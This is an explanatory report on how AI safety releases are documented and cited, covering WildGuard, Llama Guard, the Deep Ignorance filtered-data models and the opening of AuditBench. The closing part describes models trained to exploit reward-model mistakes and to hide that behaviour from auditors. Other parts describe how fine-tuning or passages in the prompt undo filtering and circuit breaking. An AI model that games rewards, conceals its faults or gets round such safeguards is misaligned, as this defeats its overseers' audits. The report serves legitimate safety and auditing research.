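At the end of the card, Ai2 provides a BibTeX entry for people to copy. Its type is `@misc`, the catch-all for works that fit no other type, and it has these parts:

- `wildguard2024`, the citation key. Writers type this label in their manuscript to call up the reference, and readers never see it.
- `author`, with the eight names joined by "and", which is how BibTeX separates people.
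- `title` and `year`.
- `eprint`, the paper's number on arXiv. The accompanying `archivePrefix` names the archive, and `primaryClass` gives arXiv's subject code, here `cs.CL` for computational linguistics.
- `url`, the address of the preprint.

Every field is correct, but BibTeX's original styles, the files that turn an entry into a printed reference, predate the use of `eprint` and `url`. The oldest common style, `plain`, ignores both fields, so a paper using it would print the authors, title and year in the WildGuard entry but not where to find the paper.

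The type for a conference paper is `@inproceedings`, which requires an author, a title, a year and a `booktitle`, the name of the volume in which the paper appeared. Optional fields include the volume number, pages, editors and publisher, and newer styles also print a `doi`. *WildGuard*, by Han, Rao and colleagues, qualifies because it appeared in the 2024 Datasets and Benchmarks track of NeurIPS, which is for papers that mainly contribute data or tests. It starts on page 8093 and has the DOI 10.52202/079017-0261. When Ai2's researchers updated their code repository, they announced the acceptance at the top of the page but left the `@misc` entry at the bottom, and it was still there in March 2026.

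Official NeurIPS records are on the proceedings site and on OpenReview, the conference's peer review site. The proceedings site has a page for each paper with its authors, volume, track and a downloadable BibTeX entry. OpenReview also has a BibTeX entry, along with the reviews, but it usually gives the conference name and track instead of the volume. The proceedings entry is better for a reference list because it describes the published volume. Copying either entry is safer than typing one by hand or getting one from a chatbot, which can produce invented details.

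Writers do not have to choose between the conference and arXiv, because one entry can hold both:

```bibtex
@inproceedings{han2024wildguard,
  author        = {Han, Seungju and Rao, Kavel and
                   Ettinger, Allyson and Jiang, Liwei and
                   Lin, Bill Yuchen and Lambert, Nathan and
                   Choi, Yejin and Dziri, Nouha},
  title         = {{WildGuard}: Open One-Stop Moderation Tools
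                   for Safety Risks, Jailbreaks, and Refusals
                   of {LLMs}},
  booktitle     = {Advances in Neural Information
                   Processing Systems},
  volume        = {37},
  year          = {2024},
  doi           = {10.52202/079017-0261},
  eprint        = {2406.18495},
  archivePrefix = {arXiv},
  primaryClass  = {cs.CL},
  note          = {Datasets and Benchmarks Track.
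                   Preprint: arXiv version 3}
}
```

The inner braces around "WildGuard" and "LLMs" stop styles from changing the capitals. The `note` field prints in every standard style, so the track and the preprint version appear even where `eprint` doesn't. The entry omits the page range, which is in the official record and which a reader with the DOI doesn't need.

The volume number is easy to get wrong. The foot of the paper's first page reads "38th Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems", but volume numbers run one behind conference numbers, so this paper is in volume 37. Volume 38 belongs to the 2025 conference, as shown on the proceedings page for another safeguard paper, *PolyGuard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

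### Preprint or proceedings

The reasons for citing the preprint are mostly practical. Anyone can read it for free, and Hugging Face recognises the link and adds a paper tag to the card. Authors can correct a preprint years later, and readers can see that they did because arXiv keeps every version with its date. Those dated versions made it possible to trace WildGuard's two sets of figures. On the day of the release there was also nothing else to cite, since the conference took place about six months later.

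The proceedings entry shows that NeurIPS accepted the paper after peer review. A reader who sees only "arXiv, 2024" in a reference list can't distinguish WildGuard from a manuscript that nobody has checked. The proceedings version is also fixed, so a score quoted from it will still be there in ten years, whereas a link to the preprint without a version number opens the latest one. Free access would be a reason to cite the preprint if the conference's publisher charged readers, but NeurIPS publishes its papers openly.

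The merged entry seems the best choice for almost any use, and a card has little reason to keep the bare `@misc` entry once its paper has been accepted. A writer who relies on details from a particular preprint version, such as the Appendix D settings, should instead cite that version by number. A paper that used WildGuard as a judge should also give the commit hash, whichever record it cites.

The change takes a developer a few minutes, but nobody at Ai2 seems to have made it between the conference in December 2024 and June 2026. This is probably ordinary neglect. Researchers write the card in the week of the release, while the paper is under review, and nothing reminds them to update it after acceptance.

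### Split records and a derived model

When some papers cite a preprint and others cite the proceedings version, citation databases compare titles, authors, years and identifiers to determine whether the references belong to one work. The identifiers don't help for WildGuard, because arXiv registered a DOI for the preprint and the proceedings version has a different one. Suppose that 60 papers cite the preprint's DOI and 40 cite the other. A database that joins the two records will show 100 citations, while one that counts by DOI will show 60 and 40 separately. In the second database, a search that finds only the proceedings record would miss 60 of the 100 citations.

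The records for *WildGuard* list its joint first authors, Seungju Han and Kavel Rao, in different orders. Han comes first on the model card and in the proceedings, but Rao comes first on a copy of the preprint whose text matches the conference version (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024). Some writers will therefore cite the paper as "Han et al." and others as "Rao et al."

People copy citation records from model cards, so an `@misc` entry on a popular model's card probably leads to many preprint citations. Third-party lists can also keep the old status. One bibliography of papers on language-model security lists WildGuard, by Han and colleagues, as an "arXiv preprint" with 30 citations, and anyone judging the paper by this entry would take it for unreviewed work. The citation count may be out of date or cover only some databases. It also can't be compared with the 124,254 monthly downloads, which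 can include the same program fetching the files many times.

Credit is less complete when people build on the model. In July 2026, the user Rinat1234 described *rt-antigravity-wildguard-v1*, a version of WildGuard that they had fine-tuned to resist attacks the original had missed. They trained it on about 25,000 examples, of which 40% were unsafe prompts, including attacks that had got past WildGuard, and the rest were safe examples from Ai2's training set. The card openly describes the model's limits and gives the training commands. Its metadata also names `allenai/wildguard` as the base model, whereas Ai2 did not name Mistral as the base model in WildGuard's metadata.

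Rinat1234 asks users to "cite the upstream wildguard paper" and link to Rinat1234's own project, but supplies no citation record. Users have to look the paper up and may find either version and either first author. The card doesn't list the WildGuard commit that the fine-tuning started from. On Hugging Face, the model's lineage goes back one step to WildGuard and stops there because Ai2's card has no `base_model` field. The developers of Mistral-7B-v0.3, which supplied the starting weights for both models, therefore get no credit in that lineage.

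## Llama Guard, a company safeguard model released in successive versions

Llama Guard is a series of safeguard models from Meta, which also makes the Llama language models. A Llama Guard model labels a prompt or a chatbot's response "safe" or "unsafe" and lists codes for the kinds of harm it finds in unsafe text. Unlike WildGuard, it doesn't classify refusals. Meta published the first version with a paper in December 2023. Version 2, the main version 3 model and version 4 have model cards but no papers. In November 2024, Meta published *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, a paper on a version 3 model that also judges images, and *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, a paper on a small, compressed version 3 model. Version 4 seems to be the newest, since Meta still called it "our latest safeguard model" in the March 2026 copy of its documentation, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. In the month before 3 June 2026, Hugging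 Face counted 5,880 downloads of version 2, 61,673 of the main version 3 model and 154,991 of version 4.

### How the first version works

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, the smallest Llama model of the time. They took prompts from a dataset Anthropic had collected for harmlessness research, had an internal Llama model write responses, and asked Meta's in-house testers to label both. This gave 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, and they used three quarters of them for training.

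Whoever runs Llama Guard gives it a list of harm categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot. In training, the researchers sometimes removed the category that an example violated from the list and changed the example's label to "safe", so the model learned to ignore harms that aren't on the list.

This design lets companies apply their own rules without retraining, but it also means the model's scores depend on the list of categories it is given. The researchers tested the model on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own rules. They measured AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall across all decision thresholds, on a scale of 0 to 100. Llama Guard scored 83.7 with its own categories, 84.7 with OpenAI's, and 87.2 when the input also contained a few examples for each category. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 85.6, so Llama Guard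 beat it only when given examples.

Llama Guard's lead over OpenAI's tool was much larger on Meta's test set, where it scored 95.3 against 76.9 for responses. But Meta labelled that set under its own rules, which include categories that OpenAI's tool lacks, such as guns. Inan and colleagues acknowledge that such differences make fair comparison difficult.

### The four versions

Meta's cards for versions 2 and 3 have no release dates, so the table uses the dates of the Llama licences that came with those versions. The date for version 4 comes from NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025), a page for the copy NVIDIA hosts. The error rates come from Meta's internal English tests, and those for versions 1, 3 and 4 are for responses. The cards are the copies of 3 June 2026.

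| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 (8B) | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2023 | April 2024 | July 2024 | April 2025 |
| Base model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout, cut down to 12 billion weights |
| Harm categories | 6, Meta's own | 11 of the 13 in the MLCommons list | The 13 from MLCommons and one from Meta | The same 14 as version 3 |
| Harmful texts missed | 13.3% | 4.2% to 27.7%, depending on category | 6.9% | 31% |
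| Harmless texts flagged | Not given | 4.0% | 4.0% | 11% |
| Limits that Meta states | Trained on English only; imperfect coverage of its own rules; open to prompt injection | No categories for elections or defamation; open to prompt injection | Weak where a verdict needs current facts; open to prompt injection | As version 3, and tested mostly with about three images |
| What Meta offers for citation | The paper | An entry for the model card | An entry for the paper on the Llama 3 models | No entry |

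MLCommons is an industry consortium that develops shared tests for AI systems. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a text to change what a model does with it. Any of the four models can misjudge a text because of gaps in what its base model learned.

Meta's card for version 2 gives the most useful error rates because it breaks them down by category. The model missed 4.2% of responses about violent crimes but 27.7% of those about self-harm, so a company running a mental health service would learn far more from the breakdown than from the overall score. The card also probably contains a copying mistake, since it gives version 1 the same F1 score (73.7) and false alarm rate (7.9%) on two unrelated public test sets. Version 2 has no paper where readers could look up the correct figures.

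### Scores that change with the test

Each time Meta released a version, it also scored the previous one on its new test set. These are the F1 scores:

| Meta's test set from | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 paper (responses) | 88.4 | | | |
| The version 2 card | 66.5 | 91.5 | | |
| The version 3 card | | 87.7 | 93.9 | |
| The version 4 card | | | about 53 | 61 |

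Every model scored lower on its successor's test than on its own. Meta attributes version 1's lower score to the increase from 6 harm categories to 11, because the model had not been trained on the added categories.

The largest fall in reported F1 score came between the cards for versions 3 and 4. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* reports a score of 61 for version 4, 8 points above version 3, which puts version 3 at about 53. *Llama Guard 3 8B* reports 93.9 for version 3. One reason may be that the newer score averages 13 categories equally, so rare harms count as much as common ones. The newer test also seems harder, since version 3 caught 93.1% of harmful responses on the old test and about 65% on the new one. The headline figures on the two cards make version 4 look much worse than version 3, although Meta's side-by-side test found it somewhat better.

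In side-by-side results, the false positive rate fell from version 2 to version 3 in English (8.1% to 4.0%) but rose in French (1.2% to 3.6%), Spanish (0.1% to 2.3%) and Portuguese (3.2% to 6.0%). Meta's description of version 3 as improving on version 2 "with much lower false positive rates" is therefore true for English but not for the other three languages.

### The same text under different categories

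Version 1 has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, guns and illegal weapons, regulated substances, and self-harm. Meta replaced them with the MLCommons list in version 2 and inserted new categories in version 3, which changed the numbering:

| Harm category | Code in version 2 | Code in versions 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation | S1 to S4 | S1 to S4 |
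| Defamation | None | S5 |
| Specialized advice | S5 | S6 |
| Privacy | S6 | S7 |
| Intellectual property | S7 | S8 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | S8 | S9 |
| Hate | S9 | S10 |
| Suicide and self-harm | S10 | S11 |
| Sexual content | S11 | S12 |
| Elections | None | S13 |
| Code interpreter abuse | None | S14 |

A verdict of "unsafe, S9" means hate in Llama Guard 2 but chemical, nuclear or similar weapons in Llama Guard 3. If researchers published such verdicts without naming the version, readers could not tell which category S9 refers to.

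The change also affects the overall verdict. If a chatbot gives a voter the wrong date for an election, the correct verdict is "safe" under version 2, which has no category for this, but "unsafe" under version 3. A verdict can also change from unsafe to safe. If a user hints at suicide and the chatbot replies with sympathy alone, the reply breaks the rules of version 1, which treat any response without links to health resources as inappropriate, "even if entirely supportive". Under the later definitions, only responses that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm are unsafe, so the sympathetic reply should pass.

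A chatbot's measured rate of harmful answers can change when a researcher updates the judge, even if the chatbot gives the same answers. These examples follow Meta's written definitions, which the models will sometimes misapply.

### What "scored with Llama Guard" leaves out

A reader who knows only that a paper's authors used Llama Guard can't tell which of the four versions they ran. A version number narrows this down but may still leave several models:

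- Version 3 comes in several sizes. According to Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B*, a page in Microsoft's model catalogue, the smallest has 13 categories and a different base model, Llama 3.2 1B. There is also an 11B model for images.
- Meta offers the 8B model of version 3 in a smaller 8-bit format. Its F1 score on English responses is almost the same (93.6 against 93.9), but it catches 78.5% of harmful responses in other languages where the original catches 80.5%.
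- Software can decide the version for the user. Mozilla.ai's documentation for its tool, *Llama Guard*, in the copy of 24 August 2026, uses the name for the 1B and 8B models of version 3 and deliberately excludes version 4.

The category definitions can differ even when the model is the same. The version 3 card defines sexual content as "erotica". For users who want full descriptions in the prompt, Meta's documentation suggests a longer definition that includes depictions of nude adults. The card's definition of specialized advice covers claims that a dangerous activity is safe, but the documentation's definition doesn't. A paper should therefore include the category text it used or state that it kept the default.

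The instruction that accompanies the categories has also changed. For version 1, Meta told users to request an assessment of the user or the agent across the whole conversation. The version 4 template limits the assessment to "ONLY THE LAST" message from that speaker. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer and then a harmless one, the two instructions should produce different verdicts.

Model cards can also change after release. In the discussion *Description of S14*, a user asked Meta to explain its new category for code interpreter abuse, which the card listed without a description. Meta added a description and replied with two examples.

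### Citing a model that has no paper

Meta asks people to cite different sources for different versions of Llama Guard. For version 2, the citation entry gives the GitHub address of the model card. That link opens the card's latest revision, and the weights are in a separate repository on Hugging Face. For version 3, Meta asks for a citation of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, its paper on the whole Llama 3 family. The paper reports how much Llama Guard 3 reduces a chatbot's harmful answers, so citing it is reasonable for some purposes, but the citation doesn't show that a writer used the safeguard model. The card for version 4 lists only the same paper, which describes the previous generation of models.

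Hugging Face's automatic links don't solve this problem. In June 2026 the site listed two papers for version 4: the Llama 3 paper and one on an MLCommons benchmark. One of the two listed for version 2 was an outside team's paper on defending against harmful content, which Meta had cited under limitations.

Researchers faced the same difficulty with datasets and software, and FORCE11, an international group of researchers, librarians and publishers, developed rules for citing both. Its Joint Declaration of Data Citation Principles (2014) sets out eight principles, including that a citation should credit everyone who contributed, include a unique, machine-readable identifier, and be specific enough for readers to check that they have the same version of the data. The identifier and description should remain available even if the data are lost.

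Smith, Katz, Niemeyer and a FORCE11 working group adapted these rules to software in *Software Citation Principles* (2016). They recommend citing the software itself, with its version or revision number, and also citing a paper about it if the paper's results matter to the work. For a model, the revision number is the commit hash. A study that used Llama Guard 3 as its judge would cite that exact model, and would also cite Inan and colleagues if it discussed how the classifier works.

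People have also tried to make model cards citable. In *Proposing bibtex entry for citation*, sasha, a member of Hugging Face's staff, wrote a `@misc` entry for the card of BLOOM, an open multilingual language model, and offered it to the card's owners. The request ended up closed rather than merged. The idea is sound on Hugging Face because the card and the weights share a repository, so one commit hash identifies both. An entry for Llama Guard 3 could look like this:

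```bibtex
@misc{meta2024llamaguard3,
  author       = {{Llama Team, Meta}},
  title        = {{Llama Guard 3 8B}},
  year         = {2024},
  howpublished = {Hugging Face repository
                  meta-llama/Llama-Guard-3-8B},
  note         = {Model weights, version 3, 16-bit.
                  Commit FULL-HASH of COMMIT-DATE}
}
```

The writer replaces the words in capitals and can add a link to that exact state of the repository. The double braces keep BibTeX from treating the team's name as a person's. Meta's own entry for version 3 puts single braces around "Llama Team, AI @ Meta", so BibTeX reads "Llama Team" as a surname.

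The hash and date are in the machine-readable record that Hugging Face keeps for each repository. The record for Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, a small model that detects attempts to manipulate a chatbot, lists the full hash under `sha` and 12 November 2025 as the date of the last change. Meta had published the model by December 2024, so the year of release alone does not identify the files. The record shows only the newest commit, so researchers have to save the hash when they run the model.

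Such an entry meets most of the FORCE11 principles. It can't credit individuals because Meta's entries for versions 2 and 3 name only a team, whereas the first paper has eleven authors. It also doesn't stop Meta from deleting the files, which a DOI would largely prevent.

### NVIDIA's safeguard model

The chip company NVIDIA also releases safeguard models, and the card for one of them, *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 Overview* (2025), has different strengths and gaps from Meta's cards. NVIDIA made the model by further training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the name starts with "llama" because Meta's licence requires this of models built on Llama. Unlike Meta, NVIDIA names its training dataset, which combines English examples from an older dataset, translations of them, and synthetic examples that another company's model labelled. The card also gives the adapter's settings, prints the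 complete prompt template, and lists separate release dates for three websites.

The results are harder to use because NVIDIA reports scores on five test sets, from 66.97 to 95.36, without saying whether they are F1 scores or accuracy. The overview gives the version as "v1.0" although the model's name ends in "v3", lists video among the input formats of a text model, and has no citation entry. The model's template has 23 harm categories, also numbered with an S, but here S9 means privacy.

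Some developers now want to abandon fixed harm categories. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* (August 2026) describes a safeguard model from the French company Mistral that answers a yes-or-no question written by the user, such as whether a text promotes violence. Mistral's researchers argue that public datasets categorize harms too differently to share one list, and that a text suitable for a cybersecurity tool may be harmful on a mental health platform. In their tests on text, Shieldstral and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B both had an F1 score of 84.9, compared with 69.1 for Llama Guard 4. Mistral competes with Meta, and its test sets don't necessarily match Meta's categories. If researchers use a model like Shieldstral as a judge, their paper should include the question they wrote, because it defines what counts as harmful.

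## Deep Ignorance, a suite released with its checkpoints and training data

In August 2025, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Deep Ignorance with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The release contains most of the materials from an experiment: 18 language models with 6.9 billion parameters each, intermediate checkpoints for most of them, the training data and the test questions. The researchers wanted to know whether removing text about dangerous biology from the training data keeps a model ignorant of the subject, and whether that ignorance lasts once others can download the model and train it further.

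### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained the *Deep Ignorance* models in two stages. Pretraining used about 500 billion tokens of English web text from 410 million documents. The second stage, called annealing, added 50 billion tokens, half web text and half selected material such as scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and question-and-answer examples.

The filter uses a list of 6,178 specialist terms, which a language model drew up from papers on the sensitive topics, and flags every document that contains at least two of them. The "strong" version deleted all flagged documents, 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The "weak" version passes flagged documents to a small classifier, which deleted 4.96% of the annealing documents. An "extra weak" version with a more lenient threshold deleted 0.94% in pretraining and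 2.02% in annealing.

The word list flags a lot of harmless text. In a test that included ordinary web pages, it found 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets.

The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of background knowledge that is close to the dangerous material but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped the 405 of the 1,273 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In a second format, called cloze, the model never sees the options side by side, and software checks which one the model gives the highest probability. The table shows percentages of correct answers.

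| Model | WMDP-Bio, 868 remaining questions | WMDP-Bio, cloze | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 42.97 | 36.34 | 56.05 |
| Extra weak filter in both stages | 38.02 | 29.37 | 55.83 |
| Strong filter in both stages | 35.37 | 24.44 | 55.53 |
| Strong filter in pretraining, weak in annealing | 33.99 | 26.77 | 57.88 |
| Baseline with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 27.42 | 24.44 | 56.43 |

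Circuit breaking trains a finished model so that its internal activity is scrambled when the forbidden subject comes up. Latent adversarial training makes the scrambling harder to undo by disturbing that activity during training.

*Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's article introducing the release, describes the best filtered models as performing near random chance on WMDP-Bio. The cloze scores fit that description, but on the multiple-choice questions, filtering closed at most half of the gap between the baseline and chance, and circuit breaking did better.

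Filtering held up much better than circuit breaking when the researchers tampered with the models. They fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, on the papers the test was based on. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the baseline, while circuit breaking wore off after a little training. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text undid it.

The filtered models had a different weakness. They did almost as well as the baseline when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but every defence failed when the researchers combined the passage with fine-tuning.

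### Why the baseline matters

Comparison with the baseline separates the effect of filtering from the effect of the models' small size. The baseline scored 43% on the multiple-choice questions and the model with the weak annealing filter scored 34%, so filtering lowered the score by about nine percentage points.

Filtering had no visible effect on LAMBADA, a test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage. After annealing, the unfiltered model scored 47.08% and the model with the strong filter in both stages scored 47.29%. The unfiltered model had scored 63.03% at the end of pretraining, so annealing caused the drop of 16 points. Comparing the filtered model with that earlier checkpoint would wrongly attribute the drop to filtering.

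O'Brien and colleagues used the same architecture, settings and total number of tokens for the baseline and filtered models. Filtering left less text, so the filtered models had to train on some of it twice to reach 550 billion tokens, a small difference from the baseline. The filter also removed a good deal of ordinary biology, so the comparison measures the effect of this filter, not the effect of removing only the dangerous text.

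No two of the released models share a recipe, so outsiders can't measure how much scores vary between training runs that differ only in random seed. The model with the weak annealing filter scores seven points higher than the baseline on LAMBADA, though there is no obvious reason why removing papers on viruses would help with that test. The gap of one or two points between the strong and weak filters on WMDP-Bio may therefore mean very little.

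### What outsiders can check, and what it would cost

The costs below are in GPU-hours, meaning one graphics processor working for one hour.

| Claim | What a checker needs | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| A released model gets the reported test score | The weights, questions and evaluation code, all public | Very low, since the model only has to answer questions |
| Filtered models resist fine-tuning | The weights, and papers for which researchers have to register | 34 GPU-hours per attack, with four attacks per model |
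| Filtered models can use a passage in the prompt | The weights and a set of 1,000 questions, or new ones written with the published prompt | Low |
| The filter removes the stated share of documents | The public unfiltered data, the filtering code and the classifier | Up to 2,880 GPU-hours |
| Filtering the data causes the ignorance | New models trained from scratch | About 15,600 GPU-hours per model |

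Checking the first two claims is reproduction. Reproducing the third would require the 1,000 questions, which aren't listed in the March 2026 copy of EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the Hugging Face page for the release. A checker who can't get them elsewhere would have to generate new ones, which makes the result a replication. The page also omits the word list and the trained classifier, although the paper links to the filtering code.

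Training one model takes about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 processors, or about $39,000 at an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. The researchers did all their pretraining under a $476,000 contract, which paid for several runs. A university group could perhaps afford to train one new filtered model and compare it with EleutherAI's baseline, but probably not to train a new baseline as well.

The checkpoints make some experiments much cheaper. To test a new filter for the annealing stage, a researcher can start from one of the models saved at the end of pretraining and train on only 50 billion tokens. That is one eleventh of the full run and would cost about $3,600 at the same price. It wouldn't test filtering of the pretraining data, which contains most of the text.

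Filtering takes less than 1% as many arithmetic operations as training, according to O'Brien and colleagues. But the filtering run occupied 80 GPUs for a day and a half, about 18% of the GPU-hours of a training run. Much of that time was probably idle because the word search runs on CPUs, though anyone renting the machines would still pay for it.

EleutherAI saved 101 checkpoints of each pretraining run and 11 of each annealing run, or one for roughly every 5 billion tokens if the spacing is even. Researchers can use them to look for the point at which the baseline learned a fact and check whether a filtered model ever began to learn it, which the final weights alone would not show.

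### The model card

The model names describe how the models were trained, so a user can work out most of a model's history from its name. In `deep-ignorance-strong-filter-pt-weak-filter-anneal-cb-lat`, "pt" stands for pretraining, "anneal" for annealing, "cb" for circuit breaking and "lat" for latent adversarial training. In other names, "e2e" stands for end to end, meaning that the same filter was used in both pretraining and annealing.

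The paper uses shorter names. The model it calls "Weak Filter" had the strong filter in pretraining and the weak one only in annealing. A reader who searches for it on Hugging Face will find `deep-ignorance-e2e-weak-filter`, which is a different model. The paper's list of released models marks this other model as part of the main experiments and leaves the right one unmarked. Most models on EleutherAI's collection page have a note on where in the paper to find their results, which clears up the confusion. The two models score within about a point of each other on WMDP-Bio, so someone who downloaded the wrong one might never notice.

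The model card for the baseline, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, covers the whole suite. The copy of 26 August 2026 has a table of all 18 models, a shorter list of four to start with, the composition of the training data and scores for 15 models. Some of these scores, including those for the extra weak filter, are not in the paper, so a writer who quotes them has to cite the card, with its date and commit hash.

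To load a particular checkpoint, the user sets `revision` to a name such as `global_step11921`, the last step of annealing. This is a branch name, which can change, so a paper should also give the commit hash. The example code on the baseline model's page mistakenly loads the model with the strong and weak filters, so a user who copies it gets a model that lacks the filtered-out knowledge.

Writing one card for the whole suite seems to have caused other errors:

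- EleutherAI describes the suite as one unfiltered baseline and 17 models with filtering or another safety measure. One of the 17 is the baseline's own state before annealing, which has neither.
- It writes that the models have had no post-training, but its table lists circuit breaking or training on false documents for eight of them.
- It calls the annealed models generally the most capable. In its own scores, the unfiltered model did better before annealing on three of the four general tests.
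- The metadata names the baseline as its own base model, so Hugging Face can't draw the model tree.

EleutherAI clearly states that the models work only in English, often repeat themselves, don't follow instructions and are not for deployment. It also invites people to try to break the filtering. But the card describes the models as resistant to tampering without mentioning that they can use dangerous information in a prompt, which the paper's abstract does mention. That omission is more serious than the slips in the list because it affects what readers will believe about filtering.

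EleutherAI directs users who need help to a channel on its Discord server, where it asks them to tag Kyle O'Brien, the lead author. It says it checks the Hugging Face discussion page less often. Users probably get faster answers on Discord, but those answers don't appear on the model's Hugging Face page, where the next person would look.

In August 2026 the card still described the original training files as forthcoming, although the collection page had already listed ten repositories for them in March. The files include the optimizer states, the running totals that the training software needs to resume a run exactly where it stopped. In a copy from 11 March, EleutherAI's repository for the strong-filter pretraining run showed only "No model card", with no link to the paper. The matching repository for the baseline, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance Model Suite*, had a short card on 4 March that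 explained the file format and linked to the paper, but it had no metadata or citation record. People repeating the training are the most likely to need these files, and they also need the most documentation.

### Preprint, workshop and conference

*Deep Ignorance* has been through two reviews since August 2025. In a December 2025 copy of his website, Casper, the joint first author, lists it as an oral presentation at a workshop. The workshop was part of the NeurIPS conference in San Diego that December, according to its own site, NeurIPS's *Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025). The paper's page on the NeurIPS 2025 website gives the abstract but no track, so it could be mistaken for a main conference paper like WildGuard's. Workshops usually have lighter review than the conference and let authors publish the work elsewhere.

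The later version of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) is marked "Published as a conference paper at ICLR 2026". ICLR is the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

The citation record on the card mentions neither. It is an `@article` entry dated 2025, with "arXiv preprint arXiv:2508.06601" in the journal field. Unlike WildGuard's `@misc` entry, it prints the preprint's number in every common style. EleutherAI could add the ICLR acceptance with a merged entry like the one shown for WildGuard.

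As with WildGuard, the appendix letters changed between versions. The training setup is in Appendix D of version 2 of the preprint and in Appendix I of the ICLR version.

### Openness about a dangerous subject

Full release conflicts with caution because nobody can recall an open model once it is out, as the University of Oxford noted when it announced the study. EleutherAI addressed this mainly by choosing a test and a filter that deal with a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The group wrote in its article that this allowed it to be "relatively transparent" about data and results. O'Brien and colleagues add that their models are weaker than other open models of their size, and that they introduced no new attacks.

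Deep Ignorance withholds one item, "our dataset of filtered pretraining data", as a precaution. The phrase could mean the documents that were removed or the documents that remained. If it means the removed documents, withholding them offers little protection, because EleutherAI published the unfiltered data and anyone with a working copy of the filter could sort it again, though it also does little to hinder researchers. If it means the remaining documents, withholding them makes the training harder to repeat and keeps nothing dangerous out of circulation.

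EleutherAI argues for openness on the grounds that developers who report filtering their training data don't describe the method, the amount removed or the measured effect, partly because of competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. Without a public experiment, outsiders would have to trust that filtering is useful.

The trade-off would be much harder with a stronger model. The unfiltered baseline is safe to publish because its knowledge is so limited. O'Brien and colleagues want larger models for future studies of filtering, but a baseline that could help someone make a weapon should stay private. Researchers would then have to give outside checkers supervised access to it, or publish the filtered model without the comparison needed to interpret its scores.

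Some biosecurity researchers would restrict only the most dangerous biological data and leave the rest open. Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast episode with Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, presents this proposal, called "Biosecurity Data Levels". Pannu also co-authored *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the same workshop. Such a rule would probably not have restricted most of EleutherAI's release, because the release consists of web text, published papers and stand-in questions.

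The sharpest criticism of the paper comes from its lead author and concerns its conclusions more than the release. O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, wrote that he might have painted "a too rosy picture of data filtering". Attackers can still fine-tune a filtered model or put the missing information in its prompt, and he now thinks the paper should have led with that. In 2025 he argued that a model with a search tool adds little, since an attacker could use the tool directly. He now calls that a mistake from the chatbot era, because AI agents help him greatly with programming he already knows how to do.

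O'Brien worries that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution for open models. One reader, who had seen little sign of this, asked which companies were doing it, and O'Brien's example in the discussion was the Chinese developer Moonshot. Another reader had objected earlier that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge from general science if someone asked indirectly. WMDP-Bio mostly tests recall of facts, so the paper's results can't settle that. The 2025 paper already reported the failures O'Brien now stresses. Two sentences in the model card would be enough to describe them to people who download the models without reading the paper.

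## AuditBench, 56 models with hidden faults for others to find

AuditBench is a set of 56 language models. Its developers deliberately trained one fault into each model, then trained the model not to reveal it. Most of the developers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They released the set in early 2026 so that others could practise alignment auditing, the search for unwanted behaviour in a model before people rely on it. A user who tries a model may not notice its fault, but a model card that names the fault gives auditors the answer.

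### The auditing game and its open replication

AuditBench follows an exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025. One team trained a model with a hidden fault. Four other teams investigated without knowing what the fault was, and three found it. Anthropic had trained the model to exploit systematic mistakes in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training so that it learns to give more high-scoring ones. For instance, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Anthropic had also trained it to conceal this behavior.

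Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which outsiders can download, and published it with its training data. They worked in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned the model on invented documents describing about 50 mistakes that reward models make. (Their post gives the number as both 52 and 51.)
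2. They sampled several answers to each prompt and trained the model to prefer those that exploited the most mistakes. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers.
3. They had Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, try to get the model to describe its fault, and used DPO again to favour answers that concealed it.

Anthropic's original team used reinforcement learning in the second stage and added a prefix to the documents in the first, so the new public model is a replication. Two techniques sometimes exposed the original model's fault. Asking the model to write the user's next message did so in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to continue a text about the assistant in the third person did so in 11.4%. Both almost always failed on the public model, so someone who tried them only there would conclude that they were useless. Sheshadri and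 colleagues changed both the base model and the training method, so nobody can tell which change caused the difference.

### Fourteen faults and four kinds of training

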